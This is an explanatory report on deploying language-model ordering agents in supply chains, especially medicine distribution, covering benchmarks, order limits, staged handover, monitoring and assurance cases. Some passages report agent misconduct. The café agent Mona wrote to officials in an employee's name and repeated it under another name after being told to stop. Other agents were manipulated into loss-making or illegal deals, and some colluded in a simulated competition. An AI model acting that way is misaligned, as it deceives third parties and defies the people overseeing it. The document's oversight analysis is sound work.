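Business schools have taught this effect since the 1960s with the beer game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides only how much to order every week. Deliveries take two weeks. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Long and colleagues gave all four roles to copies of one language model, let only the retailer see what customers bought, and ran the same 25-week game 30 times.

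| Model | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B with extra training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

In a 20-week game, GPT-5 mini spent an average of $2,142, a third less than the $3,207 average of 11 student teams. But a few very costly games raised the students' average, and the median team spent $1,735, less than GPT-5 mini's average. The best model, given a budget cap and access to customer demand, averaged $652, less than the best student team spent. The paper's text identifies this model as Qwen-3 4B, but its table of 20-week results lists it as Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. The paper's cost tables don't include a standard ordering rule, so a simple conventional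 program might have done as well.

Orders varied between runs even when customers bought exactly four cases every week. Having the model answer 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer didn't help. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy. The models overreact to backlogs, for example, or neglect goods already on the way.

More information did not always help the agents. Telling every agent what customers had just bought cut costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for the best model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility made the more advanced models do worse than with current demand alone. Data on stocks and deliveries helped little and often made the swings larger. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) summarises an experiment with people in which sharing stock information reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.

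The two remedies in the table would be harder to apply in a real supply chain. The budget cap limited spending to twice total customer demand, which a real company doesn't know in advance. The extra training pooled experience from all four roles. When the researchers trained a separate model for each role on its own costs, the agents did worse than with no training. Separate companies seldom share their costs, so most could train only on their own.

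A newer test, *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), shows how much an agent's costs depend on the software around the model. The agent plays only the retailer, and the other firms follow fixed equations. With DeepSeek-V3, costs ranged from 19,400 to 56,100 across nine ways of organising the agent. A discussion among several copies of the model produced the lowest cost with DeepSeek-V3 but the highest with GPT-4.1, though chance may explain part of this reversal.

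### Comparison with a standard rule

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) included a standard rule that sets a stock target from past demand and caps each order. The language model was Gemini 3 Flash. They tested the rule on 1,320 cases with a single firm, so their results don't cover the bullwhip effect. A score of 1 means meeting all demand with no stock left over.

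| Situation | Standard rule | Language model | Model that sees the rule's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.445 | 0.494 | 0.538 |
| Steady demand, reliable deliveries | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.771 |
| Uncertain deliveries, a quarter of orders lost | 0.154 | 0.353 | 0.385 |

The model performs worse than the rule when conditions match the rule's assumptions, because it sometimes treats noise as a trend. It performs better when orders go missing, because it can infer that a delivery isn't coming.

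The model adjusted poorly to the cost of running out. It had stock left over in 74% of periods when a lost sale cost as much as a week's storage, and in 76% when a lost sale cost 19 times as much. Under the rule, that share rose from 47% to 60%. This is a concern for medicine buyers, because running out of an antidote is more serious than running out of gloves, so the two need very different stock levels.

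Baek and colleagues also had 69 people play three of the cases. People who saw the combined proposal and the model's reasons before placing each order scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 when nobody intervened. Those who could only give general guidance every four periods scored 0.464. Reviewing each order helped in this game, but a company with thousands of products would have to choose which orders to review.

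### Shops run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an office shop where an agent called Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. The programmer Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the agent's instructions, which gave the machine's capacity and told Claudius not to order far more than that, but no software enforced the limit.

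The second phase used newer models and nearly eliminated loss-making weeks. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item. One of the most effective changes required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped much less. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and Anthropic notes that this agent ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Claudius also had no means of payment, so a person still checked every purchase. Staff could still mislead both agents, which nearly agreed to an onion contract that US law forbids. Futurism reports that an agent in a newspaper office bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

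Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, also runs a simulation. An agent manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year, and scores are averages of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Early in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy in this single-machine version would earn about $63,000. In a later version with competing machines, which isn't directly comparable, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, as Vending Times reports in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

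Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which opened in April 2026 with an agent called Mona in charge of stock, provides the most useful examples of ordering failures. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, and 120 eggs although the café had no stove. On some days Mona ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline, so the baristas took sandwiches off the menu. Financial Radars reports Andon Labs' explanation that Mona loses track of earlier orders once they drop out of the text the model can process at one time. Beer-game agents make a similar mistake when they ignore goods on the way. The remedy is to have ordinary software add stock on hand to stock on order and give the agent the total for every decision.

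A shop represents a medicine supply chain reasonably well for studying forgotten orders, missed deadlines and attempts to manipulate an agent. A hospital that falsely claims an emergency to get more of a scarce drug is manipulating the agent much as Anthropic's staff did. A shop is a poor guide to the consequences, because its staff notice surplus stock at once and its customers don't depend on that stock to stay alive. It also tests only one firm, and its stock needs few records. Mona's conduct towards officials is a warning for any regulated trade. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department in an employee's name and, after being told to stop, wrote again in another employee's name.

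### What medicines require

Good distribution practice (GDP) is the set of rules for storing and moving medicines between the manufacturer and the pharmacy. The European Union's 2013 guidelines require each wholesaler to appoint a responsible person, who may delegate tasks but not responsibility. Wholesalers may buy only from companies authorised to make or distribute medicines, and must check that authorisation. An ordering agent therefore needs a supplier list that it can't edit and that excludes any supplier whose authorisation lapses.

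Wholesalers must also keep medicines within their temperature limits in storage and transport, and have the records to show it, so choosing a carrier is a quality decision. An agent that switches from a one-day to a three-day service to save money can ruin vaccines in a box designed to stay cold for 48 hours, even if the product, quantity and supplier are all correct. The agent may read temperature data but should not be allowed to change them.

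So that drugs can be traced, most prescription packs in the EU carry a unique code, and US law requires companies to exchange electronic data about individual packages. An agent that substitutes one batch for another without recording the change could force a company to recall everything it shipped that month.

| Decision | What the agent may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder from an approved supplier | Place the order within limits | The agent |
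| Approve a supplier or customer | Collect licences and audit reports | Responsible person |
| Return goods to saleable stock | Assemble their storage history | Responsible person |
| Carry out a recall | List everyone who received the batch | Responsible person |
| Use stock that became too warm | Block it and collect the readings | Responsible person, with the manufacturer's data |
| Ration scarce stock | Calculate the options | A named person, with clinical advice |

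The guidelines explicitly make supplier approval, returns and recalls duties of the responsible person. It makes sense for that person to decide what happens to overheated stock too. Rationing needs clinical knowledge as well, because stock figures don't show which patients have no alternative treatment.

### Limits on orders, and their cost in a shortage

Software outside the agent should enforce the limits below. The figures are illustrative and assume normal demand of 1,000 packs a week. The drawbacks of the first two limits assume that demand suddenly doubles.

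| Limit | Error it catches | Cost in a real shortage |
|---|---|---|
| No order above 1,500 packs | Wrong units, panic buying | 500 packs too few every week until someone raises the cap |
| No change above 20% a week | Swings that grow upstream | About 1,600 packs too few before orders catch up |
| At most six weeks' demand in stock and on order | Slow build-up, forgotten orders | The company can't stock up before a known interruption |
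| Approved suppliers only | Falsified or unsuitable medicine | Nothing to buy if those suppliers run out |
| Hold any order more than 30% away from a standard forecast | Invented trends | Delay to correct orders, because the forecast reacts slowly |
| Stop the agent after three held orders in a month | Persistent faults | The agent stops when planners are busiest |

The limit on weekly changes would have cut the manufacturer's peak in the earlier example from 1,800 packs to 1,200 if all three firms had used it. The forecast check cannot catch errors in data that the forecast shares with the agent, such as a stock record that includes expired packs, so staff also need to count the stock physically. When the stop rule takes effect, the conventional ordering program should take over, because placing no orders would create a shortage.

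A company can prepare for shortages by letting a named person raise the agent's ordering cap for one product for a limited time, such as two weeks. The agent may request the increase but shouldn't be able to approve it. That person should compare orders with the number of packs patients received, because orders can rise through hoarding as well as greater need. The agent should still buy only from suppliers on the approved list, since shortages attract sellers of falsified medicines. The company can make this limit less restrictive by approving reserve suppliers in advance.

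Agents can also inflate their orders to get a larger share of rationed stock. Suppose a manufacturer has 600 packs, three hospitals need 300 each, and the manufacturer divides its stock in proportion to orders. If all three order what they need, each gets 200. If one hospital's agent orders 600, that hospital gets 300 and the others get 150 each. An agent whose only goal is to avoid running out has a strong incentive to do this. If all three agents double their orders, each hospital gets 200 again, but the manufacturer now sees demand for 1,800 packs when patients need 900. Dividing the stock according to past use and clinical need removes the reward for inflated orders.

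*ShortageSim* (2025) simulates drug shortages with language-model agents in the roles of the FDA, buyers and competing manufacturers. It examines how regulators' announcements affect supply decisions. It could therefore help a company write difficult test cases, but it isn't a safety test for an ordering agent.

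## Handing over in stages and monitoring afterwards

Limits on orders restrict the damage an ordering agent can do, but they don't show whether it orders well. A company can find out by increasing the agent's authority in stages and deciding beforehand which results will justify each increase. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) similarly holds that progress between stages should depend on demonstrated reliability rather than assumed readiness.

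Choosing the pass marks is harder. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), which sets out stages for agents that analyse satellite images in disasters, leaves every threshold to the organisation using the agent. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires 30 days without an action outside the authorised route before one phase can end, and more than 90% accuracy in diagnosing the causes of faults in a later phase. Thirty days without such an action show with 95% confidence only that these actions happen less than once every ten days. An agent that diagnoses 19 of 20 faults correctly passes the 90% mark, but its true accuracy could be as low as 78%. An exit criterion therefore needs a minimum number of trials as well as a pass mark.

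### Five stages

Suppose a hospital group wants an agent to place 50 orders a day. The criteria below are illustrative.

| Stage | Evidence it yields | Exit criterion | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Results on past and simulated cases | No serious error in 300 randomly chosen past orders | Behaviour on live data |
| Shadow running | Decisions on live data, none carried out | At most 8 wrong orders in 1,500 (30 days) | How stock responds to the agent's own orders |
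| Advice | How planners use the proposals | Planners reject all of 29 planted errors (29 days at one a day) | Whether the agent operates the purchasing software correctly |
| Action after approval | Complete orders in the real software | 3,000 orders with no duplicate or unauthorised action (60 days) | What happens when nobody corrects the agent |
| Action alone within limits | Results of uncorrected decisions | At most 8 wrong orders in 1,500 audited ones before the spending cap rises | Rare failures and future conditions |

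Past orders are easier to handle than live ones because staff have often corrected the records since. For example, the stock figure for 3 March may now include a delivery that nobody had entered that morning, so a test on past orders has to use the data as they stood at the time. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that passing offline tests doesn't imply safe behaviour under real workloads or on kinds of task missing from the tests.

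The advice stage tests the planners more than the agent. Their agreement with the agent is weaker evidence of its reliability than agreement in shadow running, because they see its proposal before deciding. At the approval stage, the company should count every error that planners correct as a failure of the agent. Otherwise a poor agent will qualify to work without review because careful planners caught its errors.

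The first four stages take about 120 days if nothing goes wrong, so a supplier that replaces its model every three months would withdraw each version before it qualified to act alone. The agent also can't keep adapting in the meantime, because *Evidence-Governed Adoption* would treat each changed version in a live trial as a new candidate unless a separately justified procedure covers continued learning.

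Some agents should never reach the last stage. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent that can find gaps in a company's data and start jobs to fill them on its own. The company still has a supervisor approve consequential actions, because a badly chosen job could corrupt other data without anyone noticing. The paper also justifies the agent's authority on the grounds that these repairs are reversible, which is hard to reconcile with the risk of unnoticed corruption. *CAGE-1* (2026) recommends that most companies begin with agents that only summarise information or prepare actions for approval.

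### What shadow running leaves out

Shadow running is good at exposing practical problems. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, calls it the most important discipline in a first agent project. The guide says shadow running reveals problems such as missing data, fragile connections between systems, false escalations, and corrections that employees had been making without telling anyone.

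The weakness of shadow running is that the existing controller or planner still makes every real decision, so nobody sees how the plant would respond to the agent's own decisions. Suppose a server hall is 1 °C too warm, and a learned controller would cool it by 2.2 °C before its next decision, leaving it 1.2 °C too cold. If the controller kept overreacting in the same proportion, the error would grow by a fifth each time and exceed 6 °C after ten decisions. In shadow running, the old controller brings the hall back to its target after each disturbance, so the log contains only commands that are in the right direction but somewhat too strong.

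Shadow running hides slow errors in the same way. The agent in the earlier hospital example ordered 5% too little every week and used up the spare stock in 40 weeks. In shadow running, a planner who knew about the expired packs would have ordered the full amount, so the stock would never have fallen. A reviewer might accept the weekly 5% difference between the two orders as a matter of judgement.

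Agreement with people is also an imperfect measure of quality. If the planner and the agent each get 1% of orders wrong, independently, they will disagree on about 2% of orders, and the planner will be wrong in half of those cases, so someone has to decide which was right each time. The company should also check a random sample of the orders they agreed on, because both may have used the same wrong stock figure.

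*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for learned control of liquid cooling in data centres, proposes trying the controller on a physical test bed, then running it in shadow, then introducing it into production in phases. Shadow running lets operators check performance on real data without risk, as the paper says, but only the test bed and the live phases can show how cooling equipment responds to the controller. For the first live runs, an operator can keep the old controller ready to take over and choose a cool day, when there is more time to recover. An ordering agent can start with a few products that have ample stock, but the trial must last longer than a delivery cycle so that the agent has to deal with the results of its own orders.

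### The written case for approval

Before the last stage, somebody has to decide whether this evidence is enough. An assurance case is a written argument for that decision. It breaks a claim about the system into smaller claims and explains why the evidence supports each one. It also states the remaining doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* proposes that engineers write such a case before they give a system more autonomy, and that they include the system's operating conditions, the definition of failure and the changes that would invalidate the evidence.

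The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has explored such safety cases for AI, working with industry for seven months on computer vision and data classification in nuclear installations (ONR, 2026). Its funding proposal included plans to outline mock safety cases for specific applications. The resulting report, *Regulatory sandboxing*, is not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team will assess any real application.

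For a learned cooling controller, the main claim might be that the server hall will exceed its temperature limit no more than once in 400 years. This claim rests on the earlier argument for adding a separate over-temperature trip. If the trip fails only 1 time in 200, the controller can start to overheat the hall as often as once in two years and the claim still holds.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Stated doubt | Response |
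|---|---|---|---|
| The controller starts to overheat a hall less than once in two years | Six unit-years of supervised running in fifty halls without a dangerous failure | All of it was in spring | Use the old controller in hot weather until there are summer results |
| The trip fails less than 1 time in 200 | Component data and regular tests | Trip and controller may share a sensor | Trace the wiring and fit a separate sensor if necessary |
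| The fallback controller can take over within 100 seconds | Timed tests at full load | Dirty chillers lose reserve capacity | Repeat the test every quarter |
| The hall runs the version that engineers tested | Daily check of the software's digital fingerprint | Someone could change a limit without changing the software | Include the limits in the check |

The doubt about the sensor could invalidate the whole argument. If 5% of the controller's dangerous failures come from a sensor fault that also disables the trip, the hall overheats about once in 37 years rather than once in 400. The doubts about the four smaller claims also add up. If the company is 95% confident in each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

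The main criticism of assurance cases is that people can write them to confirm a decision they have already made. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers who write a case for their own system may try to demonstrate its safety instead of assessing it impartially. They may then look mainly for supporting evidence. For example, a project team that has promised savings by the summer has a strong reason to accept spring data as sufficient. Listing doubts doesn't automatically solve this. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that the search for doubts can become superficial without a systematic process, since cases often rest on assumptions that nobody has written down.

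The usual remedy is a challenge by people who didn't build the system and don't benefit from its approval. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) advises reviewers to ask the developer which parts of the safety case are weakest, ideally after forming their own view. They may also want to judge the remaining risk before reading the developer's assessment, so that it doesn't influence them. The paper holds that nobody can accept the remaining risk until someone has dealt with each doubt or assessed its consequences.

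*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording each doubt, the claims it affects and its source, such as an expert review or an incident report. The form makes it easier to see that one faulty sensor would undermine several claims. Independent reviewers can still share the developer's assumptions, especially if they come from the same industry. They also need the authority to stop the approval, because a project team can outvote or ignore advisers.

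### Monitoring under draft Annex 22

Approval rests on evidence about the past, so the company has to keep checking that the system and its surroundings haven't changed. For fixed models in drug plants, section 10 of the draft Annex 22 published by PIC/S divides this work into five parts. At the vial-inspection plant they would work as follows:

- **Change control.** The company must fully justify any decision not to retest after a change. Physical objects count too, so a new supplier's glass is a change even if the software is identical.
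- **Configuration control.** A stored fingerprint of the model file can reveal unauthorised changes.
- **Performance.** Staff regularly measure the detection and false-reject rates, which can worsen if a lamp fades.
- **Input range.** Staff check that the images still resemble those covered by the approval, using defined measures of drift.
- **Human review.** Where a person's final decision has justified less testing, the company keeps records of the reviews, which may have to cover every output.

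The draft doesn't specify how often to check or how much change is acceptable. Input checks can be very fast. Suppose image brightness averages 100 units, with a standard deviation of 5 between vials. The average over 100 vials then has a standard error of 0.5, so a lamp that has faded by 2% is detectable after those 100 vials. Finding out whether the fading has made the model miss cracks takes much longer, because someone has to establish which vials are cracked. Staff can speed this up by sending known defective vials past the camera every shift.

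ISPE proposed merging the performance and input clauses to simplify the text. Keeping them separate seems better because each check can miss what the other finds. Brightness may drift without affecting detection, and the model can miss a new kind of crack even when every measure of image drift is normal.

ISPE also objected to reviewing every output and would prefer automated monitoring that alerts experts when results cross set thresholds. This would save a lot of work, and reviewing every output did not expose the deviation tool's fault at the packaging site. But automated alerts cover only what somebody thought to measure, so a company that follows ISPE's approach should also have people audit a random sample.

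### How long it takes to notice more errors

Suppose an agent normally gets 1% of its actions wrong, and the company wants to know if the rate rises to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting the rise. The number of outputs to audit is approximately

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 1.282 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / (0.02 − 0.01)]² ≈ 1,180

or about 1,200 in round numbers. The values 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 90%. At 50 audits a day, this takes 24 days. Auditors should expect 12 errors at the old rate and 24 at the new one, and can raise the alarm at 18, which comes close to the intended error rates.

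The harm done in those 24 days depends on how many actions the agent takes. At 50 actions a day, it makes about 12 more mistakes than usual before the test ends. At 10,000 a day, it makes 2,400 more, which would cost $480,000 to repair at $200 each. Auditing 400 actions a day would cut the delay to 3 days and the repair cost to $60,000, but would take about 13 hours of work a day at two minutes per action. The company can compare the costs of auditing and repair before it decides how many actions to audit.

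Waiting for a full block of 1,200 outputs is also inefficient. If the error rate doubles halfway through a block, the block will contain about 18 errors on average, so the alarm will sound only about half the time. A control chart avoids this by updating the evidence continuously. The simplest type plots each day's errors against a fixed limit, while a cumulative-sum chart keeps a running score. Each audited output lowers the score by 0.0144, each error raises it by 1, and the score can't fall below zero. An alarm sounds when the score reaches 5.5.

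| Rule, with 50 audits a day | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 errors in one day | 72 days | 13 days |
| At least 4 errors in one day | 625 days | 56 days |
| Running score reaches 5.5 | About a year | 16 days |

The running score is the best choice for detecting a small, lasting rise in errors, because it adds up days that are only slightly worse than normal. The daily limit is still useful for sudden failures. If half of all outputs were wrong, it would trigger an alarm on the first day. The figures assume that errors are independent, so a company whose errors cluster will get more false alarms and should raise its limits.

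A single order for falsified medicine is still reason enough to stop the agent, whatever the charts show.

### Logs and near misses

When an alarm sounds, investigators have to find out why the agent acted as it did. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends logging the information retrieved, the permissions checked and any human intervention, in addition to the record of who changed what. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises companies to set up such a log before deployment and keep it searchable.

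The log has to contain the information as it was when the agent acted. A stock record from March will have changed by June, so a link to the current record won't show the figures the agent used for a March order. A company can test its logs by picking ten decisions at random each month and asking someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct them. If that person can't tell which stock figure or model version the agent used for an order, the company should fix the log before an incident occurs.

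Near misses are errors that a safeguard stopped before they did harm, such as a blocked order or an overheating hall that the trip brought under control. They are valuable because they are much more common than accidents. If the trip fails 1 time in 200, there will be 199 near misses for every overheated hall. In the assurance case above, the company assumed that the controller would need the trip once in two years. If that were right, the chance of three or more activations in the first year would be only 1.4%, so three activations would make the assumption very doubtful. The company can then withdraw the controller's authority instead of waiting for an accident.

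Software should record near misses automatically where possible, because staff might not report an error that had no consequences, particularly if reporting it creates work or reflects badly on them. The company should compare the number of near misses with the number of actions, as with failures.

### When to retest or withdraw authority

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for clear criteria for releasing, updating and retracting agents. These criteria are best written before the agent starts work, since a manager who has come to depend on it may be reluctant to switch it off. The following events should have consequences for the ordering agent or the cooling controller.

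| Event | Authority in the meantime | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier updates the model | Old version continues, new one runs in shadow | All stages for the new version |
| New instructions, tool or document index | Action after approval | Offline tests of affected tasks, then approved actions |
| New site, product or equipment | Advice only for the new use | Tests with data from the new use |
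| Inputs outside the tested range | Fallback takes over at once | Tests that cover the new range |
| Control chart alarm | Action after approval | Explanation of the cause, then a new audited sample |
| Unauthorised action | None | Check of permissions and limits, then all stages |
| Change to a safeguard or to staffing | Action after approval | Timed takeover and a revised assurance case |

A supplier's update is the hardest change to handle because the company may not control its timing. If the old version remains available, it can keep working while the new one goes through its first stages, and the company loses little. If the supplier switches versions overnight, the company has to go back to using the AI only for advice or to ordering manually. A purchasing contract should therefore guarantee that the old version stays available for at least the 120 days that the stages take. A company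 could justify shorter stages for an update that changes very little, but only after comparing the two versions.

The change in staffing is easy to overlook because the AI system itself hasn't changed. CISA lists drifting plant models and bypassed safety processes among the significant risks of AI in operational technology. If a technician disconnects an alarm for maintenance and forgets to reconnect it, for example, the assurance case relies on a safeguard that is no longer in place.

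### Keeping people able to take over

Returning to manual control works only if someone can still do the job. If a hall needs an emergency takeover once every two years and twelve operators share the shifts, each will face a real one about every 24 years. Normal work therefore gives them almost no practice.

The best evidence on skill loss comes from other occupations. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots still scanned instruments and handled the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If plant operators are similar, they will remember how to open a valve but may be slow to notice that a sensor is wrong.

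A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that Polish endoscopists performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced AI assistance. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

Recent practice seems to help pilots fly manually. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) compared 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The study didn't assign anyone to extra drills, so it is indirect evidence that drills work.

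A data centre could give each of its twelve operators four takeover drills a year, 48 in total. Some should start with a misleading sensor reading instead of an announcement that the controller has failed, because diagnosis is probably the first skill to fade. Some should also take place at night, when fewer colleagues are available. Twenty-nine successful takeovers in a row would show with 95% confidence that operators succeed at least 90% of the time, and that many drills would take about seven months. Drills on live equipment carry some risk, so the centre could run the difficult faults in a simulator and practise the physical steps when the hall is cool and lightly loaded.

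For ordering, planners could buy a different group of products by hand each month, without seeing the agent's proposals. This keeps their knowledge of suppliers and delivery times current. It also gives the company a fresh measurement of how well people do the job, which it needs to judge whether the agent is still the better choice.
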